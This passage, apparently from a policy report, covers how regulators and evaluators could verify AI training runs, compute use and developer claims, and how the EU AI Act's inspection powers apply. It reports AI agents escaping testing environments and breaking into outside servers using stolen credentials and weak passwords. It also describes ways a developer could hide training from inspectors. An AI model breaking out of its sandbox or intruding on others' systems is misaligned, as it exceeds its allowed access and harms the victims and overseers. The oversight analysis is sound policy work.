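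The count works like the nuclear accounts. Suppose manufacturers have sent 1 million chips to a country, and its operators declare 940,000 in use and 50,000 scrapped. The missing 10,000 would fill two clusters of 5,000, and inspectors could treat every missing chip as a real gap. The scrapped chips deserve as much attention, because reporting working chips as broken is the easiest way to hide a cluster of 5,000 unless operators have to hand in the remains.

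An inspectorate would have the most trouble accounting for AI chips already sold. Companies have sold millions without any public register of where they went, and smugglers have moved some of them. Inspectors starting now would have to rely on manufacturers' sales records and owners' voluntary reports, and might need years to reconcile the two. The problem should fade as newer chips come to matter more than the missing old ones, though old chips can still do useful work in large numbers.

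A hidden cluster needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might tell inspectors about it. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as simple and nearly ready to use, but note that nobody knows how well they would work if the workforce is loyal. A reward large enough to cover the loss of a career would probably make people more willing to come forward.

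### Operator and tenant

Up to four parties may have an interest in one rack. One company owns the building, another may own the chips, a developer rents them, and the developer's customers have data on them. If a law covers only one of these parties, inspectors will face disputes over access.

In some data centres, tenants keep their own machines in locked cages, and the operator supplies power and cooling. In *Stoner v. California* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room. A data centre operator who unlocked a tenant's cage for an inspector would be in a similar position, so a warrant for the building should also name the cage.

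A cloud company owns the machines it rents out and can show an inspector the hardware, but a 1986 federal law generally bars it from handing over customers' stored data without a legal order. It also cannot always read that data. Some newer chips encrypt a customer's work even against the machine's owner, so an operator that says it does not know what a customer is computing may well be telling the truth.

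The operator's own business records are easier to get. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no constitutional ground to object when the government subpoenaed the bank's records of his account. The Court limited that reasoning in a 2018 case about mobile phone location records, but a bill for chips looks much more like a bank record than a location record.

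Cloud operators already record which chips each customer used and for how long, for billing. Ansari describes a proposal for operators to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal threshold, without looking at data or code. Customers could avoid the warning by splitting work between operators. If the threshold were 10 million chip-hours, a developer that bought 4 million from each of three operators would pass it without triggering a warning. A regulator would notice only if it received all three sets of records and the operators had checked who really owned each customer, since the developer could rent through three separate companies.

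The same records let inspectors test what a developer tells them. If operators billed a developer for 30 million chip-hours last year and its declared work adds up to 24 million, the developer has to explain the other 6 million. Much of the gap may be machines that it paid for but left idle. Inspectors can ask for the job logs from the weeks when the gap arose without reading anything from the rest of the year.

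These roles suggest how to divide the duties. The developer needs the licence, because it decides what to train. The operator should have to register its chips, keep billing records, check its customers' identities and admit inspectors to the building. It should also include a warning in every large customer's contract that inspectors may come, so that the customer cannot claim surprise or sue the operator for letting them in.

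Other tenants need protection too. An AI developer's machines may stand beside a hospital's, and a search of shared equipment could expose patients' records. DORA gives such tenants modest protection by letting a company tell its overseer in advance how a planned inspection would affect customers outside finance. An AI law could go further and keep inspectors away from any tenant below the threshold. But it could not limit inspections to licensed developers, because a company training illegally would not have a licence.

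If a tenant refuses entry, fining the operator would punish the wrong company. The regulator could instead ask a judge to order the operator to disconnect the tenant's machines from the network, leaving the data intact, until the inspection takes place. A developer that had rented 10,000 chips at $2 an hour would be paying $480,000 a day for machines it could not use, and any training run in progress would stop.

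## Inspecting a training run

Chip counts, electricity meters and bills show how much computing a developer could have done, but inspectors need the records its engineers made during the run to find out what computing it actually did.

During a training run, the chips adjust the model's weights slightly after each batch of data. Each adjustment is one step. Engineers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that they don't have to start over after a crash. After this first stage, called pre-training, most developers continue with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a faulty program, and the chips adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

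| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Secret it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Which chips ran which job, and for how long | What the job was for | The scale and pace of the developer's research |
| Code | How the chips would adjust the weights | Whether the run used this version | Training methods and the model's design |
| Data records | What the model learned from | Whether the list is complete | Data sources, and sometimes customers' data |
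| Checkpoints | What the model could do at each stage | What the developer used it for | The weights, and so the model itself |
| Evaluation results | What the developer knew about the risks, and when | Results of tests it chose not to run | Weaknesses in the model's safeguards |
| Staff | Decisions and worries that nobody wrote down | Anything people are afraid to mention | Whatever the person knows, including other projects |

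The developer controls nearly everything in this table, so inspectors have to check one item against another. If the developer deletes a forbidden run from its job logs, the run still appears in the data centre operator's bills. If it relabels the run as a small experiment, inspectors can ask for the checkpoints, which will be several terabytes in size and too large to have come from a small experiment.

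Early checkpoints matter as well as the finished model. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a testing ground. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Apollo Research, a company that tests models for signs of deception, argued in September that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

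The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators of such incidents to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, which could take weeks or months. This would be impossible if the developer had already deleted its old checkpoints, so a law should set how long developers must keep them.

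### Re-running a sample of the steps

Inspectors can check the records of a run by repeating part of it. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed such a scheme in 2023. In a simple version, each time the developer saves a checkpoint, it gives the inspectorate a hash of the checkpoint and a hash of the data used since the previous one. After the run, inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. They load the earlier one, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they arrive at the later one. The hashes stop the developer from altering its records once it knows which ones the inspectors want.

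Suppose a run took 58 days on 50,000 chips and left 2,000 checkpoints, and the developer falsified the records for 5 per cent of the stretches between them. If inspectors re-run 60 stretches:

chance of picking a false one = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

Inspectors would repeat only 3 per cent of the training. That would occupy all 50,000 chips for about 42 hours and, at $2 a chip-hour, cost about $4.2 million. If the developer had falsified a single stretch, the sample would have only a 3 per cent chance of including it. A short burst of training at the end can add a dangerous skill, so inspectors should always re-run the last few stretches as well as a random sample.

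Recomputing an honest training run produces slightly different weights, because thousands of chips add up numbers in slightly different orders and round each sum. Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference, and a cheat can try to hide within it. In 2021 a group of researchers published proof-of-learning, a method that checks training records by recomputation. Some of them later showed how to forge records that would pass.

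Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat than pre-training because the model's attempts at a task are partly random and may use websites or software that have since changed. Inspectors can use saved transcripts of the attempts to check that the weights changed as they should have, but they cannot easily check that the transcripts are genuine.

Recomputation also uses the code, data and weights together, which are nearly all of a developer's secrets. Inspectors would therefore have to run it on the developer's premises, probably on the developer's own chips, which they would have the same reasons to distrust as an arms inspector has to distrust a measuring device built by the host. Above all, recomputation tests only the runs the developer has declared.

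### The compute account

To look for undeclared runs, inspectors can compare the computing a developer had available with the computing it declared, much as nuclear inspectors balance a plant's plutonium. Suppose a developer has 50,000 chips that can each do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. It uses 40 per cent of that capacity over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

50,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

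If the developer has declared 2 × 10²⁶ operations, 1.1 × 10²⁶ are unexplained, which is enough for another large run.

The developer may have used the missing operations innocently, on failed runs, small experiments or answering customers' questions. Or the inspectors may have overestimated how busy the chips were. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and if these ran at 26 per cent of capacity instead of 40, the totals would match. An error of 5 percentage points in that percentage, either way, changes the total by about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so inspectors could detect a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations but not one of 3 × 10²⁵. They therefore need measurements of how busy the chips were, which the developer's engineers usually collect anyway.

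Differences in number format can also create an apparent gap. A common type of AI chip does about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on more precise 16-bit ones. If the 2 × 10¹⁵ figure was for 8-bit numbers and the developer used 16-bit ones, its real capacity was about half as large and the gap disappears. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that technical ambiguities in counting compute create loopholes in laws that depend on those counts. Lawmakers would have to say, for example, whether a developer must count a run that crashed, or the compute it used to generate artificial training data.

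### Why compute is a poor trigger

Several laws and proposals regulate models based on the compute used to train them. California's law on frontier AI, for instance, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Requiring a licence for each run above that threshold would therefore have missed most of the models a leading developer released that year. The unexplained compute in the example above would have been enough to train any of those it missed.

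Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a shared limit on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training, so lower is better. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing this loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137, while o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

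Anthropic has an interest in how governments write these rules, but Kaplan still supported checks on developers. He preferred a mix of measures, including tests of a model's abilities after training, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, outside auditors stationed at the developer, and a delay before the developer uses a new model internally to build the next one.

It is still hard to train a leading model without a great deal of compute, even if no single run is enormous, so a law could require a licence from any company whose total compute in a year passes some amount. This would fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies instead of models. Illinois has used revenue as its test instead. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028, according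 to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

### From typed questions to a desk in the office

Outside testers have usually seen much less than an inspector would need. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access to a model:

- **Black-box** access lets evaluators type questions and read the answers, sometimes with the reasoning the model wrote on the way.
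- **Grey-box** access adds a partial view inside, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.
- **White-box** access lets them examine the model's internal workings in full and train it further to see what it could learn.

Testers with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but they also learn more secrets. Someone who analyses enough of the model's next-word probabilities can work out parts of its design. Someone who can switch off the safeguards learns how to get round them, and could misuse the unguarded model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may also accidentally carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms.

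Testers also have limited time. Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025.

The evaluator also has secrets to protect, because a developer that saw the test questions could train its model to answer them, and the results would then mean little. Google has tried an arrangement in which it "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to a post by three of its researchers that MINT Lab quotes. This works like the information barriers that arms inspectors designed for warheads, but it protects the inspector's secrets as well as the host's.

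An evaluator with full access to one model learns nothing from it about other models they don't know exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls this "portfolio blindness". An audit may correctly find that a company's best-known product is safe but miss a riskier model that only its staff use. The paper argues that auditors should examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Employee-like access partly addresses the problem, because an evaluator who can read internal documents and talk to engineers may learn of a model that the company did not mention.

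### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels to show how far people can rely on an audit's conclusions. Their cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and access | Can it find a hidden training run? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; questions to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | No | $300,000 to $600,000 |
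| 2, moderate | Months; a partial view inside the main models, samples of training logs, compute records, interviews | No | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Yes, if it is large and the compute accounts are good enough | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; logs that reveal tampering, tests of the chips, surprise visits by several teams | Yes, even if it is fairly small | Several million dollars a year |

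The January 2026 paper recommends level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It describes the top two levels as not yet feasible, but says level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon.

At levels 1 and 2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so the audits that were feasible at the start of 2026 can catch carelessness but probably not fraud. Moving from level 2 to level 3 requires technical progress, especially reliable accounts of compute use, and authority for auditors to examine any system or decision. A legislature could grant that authority now.

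Cost is unlikely to prevent audits. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest company covered by the Illinois law 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. Finding enough qualified auditors may be harder.

### METR's pilot with four companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It could test the models and read their raw written reasoning, and the companies answered questions about how staff used and monitored the agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that such agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it hard to shut down.

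METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved the non-public information that METR could publish. No company had a right to approve the public report itself, though each saw a draft a week before publication. METR presents this as an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval.

Any company could also have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. A company with alarming evidence had the most reason to leave, so a pilot on these terms would tend to produce reassuring results. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot know whether a fifth joined and left. Publishing the list of participants on the first day would let readers see whether any had left.

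METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies. It therefore set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider important to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions. A bank examiner also needs the bank's cooperation but, unlike METR, does not have to worry that the bank will refuse the next examination.

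### Six evaluators at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would work inside the company. They have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues.

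According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the subjects still off limits to the evaluators include customers' data, protected communications with lawyers, and the models' architecture, meaning how their calculations are arranged. Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally share architectural details after an internal review if the matter is important enough. The METR team works apart from the rest of METR, so that even colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see what it learns.

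Excluding customers' data and lawyers' advice does little harm to most inspections of a training run. Excluding the model's architecture does more harm, because an evaluator needs it to re-run part of the training. The evaluator also needs it to work out independently how much compute the run needed, since the architecture determines how many operations each training step takes.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of Anthropic's three. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

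### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
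- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a narrower task than the broad survey METR had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will analyse the insides of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

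Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that it expects to deepen its own, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

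The approval rule is the most damaging of these limits because the company would learn of the conversation before an engineer could disclose a hidden problem. Private interviews at nuclear plants prevent this. The narrow scope also matters because, as thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it describes "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers have made public and denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI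 Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its models think. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. Wang said the firings signaled to remaining staff that anyone who worked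 closely with such groups could be next.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. If the researchers gave METR secrets it did not need to see, the company had a legitimate grievance. But other employees now know that three people who worked with outside evaluators lost their jobs, and they do not know exactly what the three did wrong. That alone could make them say less to the next evaluator.

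Under a rule like the one that protects nuclear workers from retaliation, OpenAI would have to justify with evidence any decision to fire or discipline an employee who had reported a concern. The nuclear rule covers people who report to the government, so an AI law would have to extend it to people who report to evaluators like METR. The law should also list what staff may tell evaluators.

### Who controls the report, and who pays

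A separate METR study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded in a post that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that publishing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show rivals how to go faster too.

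That is a reasonable argument for hiding the details from rivals, but not from everyone. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. No American regulator currently has a general right to the full report.

The agreements give evaluators some protection. METR's team at Anthropic can say publicly that it considers a redaction excessive, without revealing what was redacted. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined, so readers would know that something was missing but not how important it was.

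Money is another source of influence. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Donors and foundations fund it, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. But it relies on developers for large amounts of free computing credit and for access that only they can grant, and a developer could weaken METR's work by withdrawing either.

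Other evaluators may have closer ties to the developers. According to press reports cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of the four assessors, but Goodfire declined. Under the Illinois law, developers will choose and hire their own auditors, as companies do with their accountants. Brundage and colleagues accept this at the lower levels, with disclosure and waiting periods before auditors take jobs at the companies they audit. From level 3, they want someone other than the developer to pay the auditors.

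### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect.

An OCC examiner enters a bank under a statute and can question its officers under oath. METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation and cannot legally compel anyone to answer. A bank can also show its examiners confidential advice from its lawyers and keep the right to withhold it from everyone else. An AI company that showed such advice to METR might lose that right, which gives it a good reason to refuse. Congress could fix this by extending the banking rule.

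Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The Federal Reserve's teams at the largest banks were about three times that size in 2014, but those banks are much bigger than AI developers. Twenty examiners at a bank with 200,000 staff means one for every 10,000, while six evaluators at a developer with 5,000 would mean one for about every 830. Still, Krell is right that six people who must keep up with internal documents and also design their own tests will leave a lot unread.

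Examiners can depend on the industry's money too. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises. A bank cannot refuse to pay or choose a different examiner, but it can sometimes change regulators by changing its charter, as the large mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007, shortly before it nearly collapsed. METR's funding from donors protects it from pressure over fees, but the donors can stop giving, and nothing guarantees that others will replace them.

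**Secrecy.** The public can learn more from AI evaluators than from bank examiners. Bank examination reports stay confidential, while METR can publish its findings about Anthropic with narrow redactions. Publication may make AI companies less candid with evaluators, as it could make banks less candid with examiners.

A bank that ignores its examiners can face a public order, daily fines and the removal of its managers, but an AI evaluator can only publish its findings or stop working with the company. If METR discovered an undeclared training run at Anthropic, it could tell the public, but only Anthropic could decide whether to stop the run.

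## Using the powers that exist over AI developers in 2026

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies invited them. Since 2 August 2026, however, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand information from AI developers and access to their models, and to fine those that refuse. No American official has a comparable power. Three states have passed narrower laws, and the federal government has relied on export controls, which Congress wrote for another purpose.

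### The AI Act, article by article

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that these rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add other models to the group.

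Under Article 91 the Commission can require a developer to send the technical documents that the Act makes it keep, and any other information officials need to check compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* lists what each request must state, including its purpose, its deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Covering incomplete answers matters because a training log with a column missing may contain nothing false. Lawyers may send the answer, but the developer stays responsible for it. A company can still answer narrowly, and officials who don't know that a model exists can't ask about it by name.

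The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model by testing it directly. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it needs one of two reasons. Either the developer's answers under Article 91 were not enough to judge compliance, or officials want to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Full answers give a developer grounds to dispute the first reason but not the second. The Commission may appoint outside experts and ask for access through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or by other technical means, including source code.

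Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer meet its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can avoid such a request by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether the developer breaks the rules on models, gives a misleading answer, ignores a requested measure or refuses access for an evaluation. The Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

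Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, must protect it against hackers and must delete it when they no longer need it. Unlike the American Trade Secrets Act, Article 78 does not itself make a leak a crime. The EU must compensate companies for damage that its institutions unlawfully cause, so a developer could sue over stolen weights, but it would have to prove that the thief got them from an EU institution.

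### Employee-level access, with the logs off

Article 92 leaves open how much of a model officials may see. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) addressed this in July 2026. Access may include the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it, and may extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be, so that a developer can't provide one too slow for the tests to finish.

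This resembles the nuclear rule that gives resident inspectors the same access as plant staff. On paper, it is wider than any access the outside evaluators have obtained by agreement. For example, METR's team at Anthropic cannot normally see a model's architecture, which anyone with the weights and code could work out.

The Commission may also require a developer to switch off logging of what officials do, as far as a sound and confidential evaluation requires it. That stops the developer from guessing what the officials suspect. But a security team also relies on those logs to notice when someone has stolen an official's password and is copying the weights. Keeping the logs but sealing them would be safer, so that the developer could read them only if there were signs of a theft.

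When it appoints outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both have agreements with developers. The rule does not disqualify experts with such ties, which is sensible because a strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to run the tests. Developers can object to an expert but have no veto.

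The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case for a fine. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health, and evidence that at first sight shows a breach. The regulation sets no minimum time for the developer to reply, so this is the Commission's fastest power.

The Commission's power to impose interim measures may also be the easiest to challenge. The AI Act required the Commission to write detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, but none of the articles on evaluations, measures and fines mentions interim measures. A developer would argue that the Commission had given itself a power that only the EU's legislature could grant. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer quoted by MLex (2026), goes further and says that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market at all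 and that fines are the limit of its power. That seems to conflict with Article 93, which lets the Commission request a restriction and fine a developer that ignores it. But Scannell is right that officials would struggle to remove a model that people could still reach over the internet.

### Entering the building

None of these articles on models gives officials the right to enter a building. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added that right to the Act in July 2026 as Article 75a, but only for AI systems, meaning things built on models, such as chatbots. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and its model, as with ChatGPT and Claude. It also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. These powers took effect on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI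 Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

*Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows officials inspecting a system to enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the use of force would not be arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. By contrast, an American judge issuing a warrant would at least ask why the agency had picked that company.

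A company that refuses entry can face a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion:

€40 billion ÷ 365 × 5% ≈ €5.5 million a day

That is five times the rate in the EU's financial technology law, DORA, and Article 75c, which sets the penalty, has no six-month limit.

This right of entry would be of little help in investigating a training run. It covers only premises in the EU, and the leading American developers do most of their training elsewhere. Officials entering a European office could examine data on any kind of storage, but they might find few of the people who had built the model. The inspection must also concern the duties that apply to systems. Some of the most demanding, the rules for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, start in December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, officials could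 mostly check for banned uses, such as generating sexual images of people without their consent, and for proper labelling of AI-made content.

Officials might still learn something about a model this way. They may use information from an inspection for the purposes of the whole AI Act, including its rules on models. If officials checking a chatbot copied an email about a dangerous test result, the Commission could try to use it in a case about the model the chatbot runs on. The developer would object that the inspection had been a pretext, and a court might agree if the officials had no real question about the chatbot. Extending Article 75a to models would be simpler.

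### Two summer accidents and the first requests

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that by May, OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work. Four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos, whose hacking ability had alarmed governments, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that it was unclear what "access" meant. The Commission's new powers may have helped to secure this access, but that summer's accidents had also given both companies a reason to look cooperative.

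The first was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that more than 700 agents were involved. Anthropic then reviewed over 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a testing partner had left an internet connection open by mistake, and that Claude got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

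The Commission used its new powers for the first time in late August, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. According to Mondaq, the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release, and sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

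A small team has to read the answers. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was hiring 38 more people to monitor AI companies, while The Next Web put the team at 36 when enforcement began. That is roughly one official for each company covered by the copyright requests alone.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But ECO reports that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. This lack of knowledge is more worrying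 than the slow start, because a developer cannot report an escape it has not noticed, and officials would have to look at the raw logs to find it.

The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. Two days later, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. As far as the public record shows, in its first four months of enforcement the Commission had not demanded access to a model under Article 92, inspected a developer's premises or fined anyone.

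### Models that are still in testing

The planned investigations may fail because the models were in testing when they escaped, and some were unreleased. The AI Act has two research exemptions. One, which ETO AGORA reproduces, covers models that exist solely for scientific research and development, so it is a poor fit for companies that sell their models. The other covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about how broadly the second exemption applies.

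According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market. The wording of the Act gives little support for applying it to an escaped model. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for use in the course of business, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone. Real-world testing means a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which excludes an accidental escape. The Commission's position is still appealing as policy. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets loose.

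The Commission also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) similarly explains that a developer places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. The Commission would have a good argument that the escaped models were on the market if OpenAI's staff were already using them in their daily work, but a much weaker one if the models had only ever run in tests.

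A third argument does not depend on whether the escaped models were on the market. Both companies already sell other models with systemic risk, and Article 55 requires them to deal with risks from developing such models as well as from selling them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could treat the accidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would still have to connect the accidents to a model that the Act covers, which may be possible if the tested models were successors to ones already on sale.

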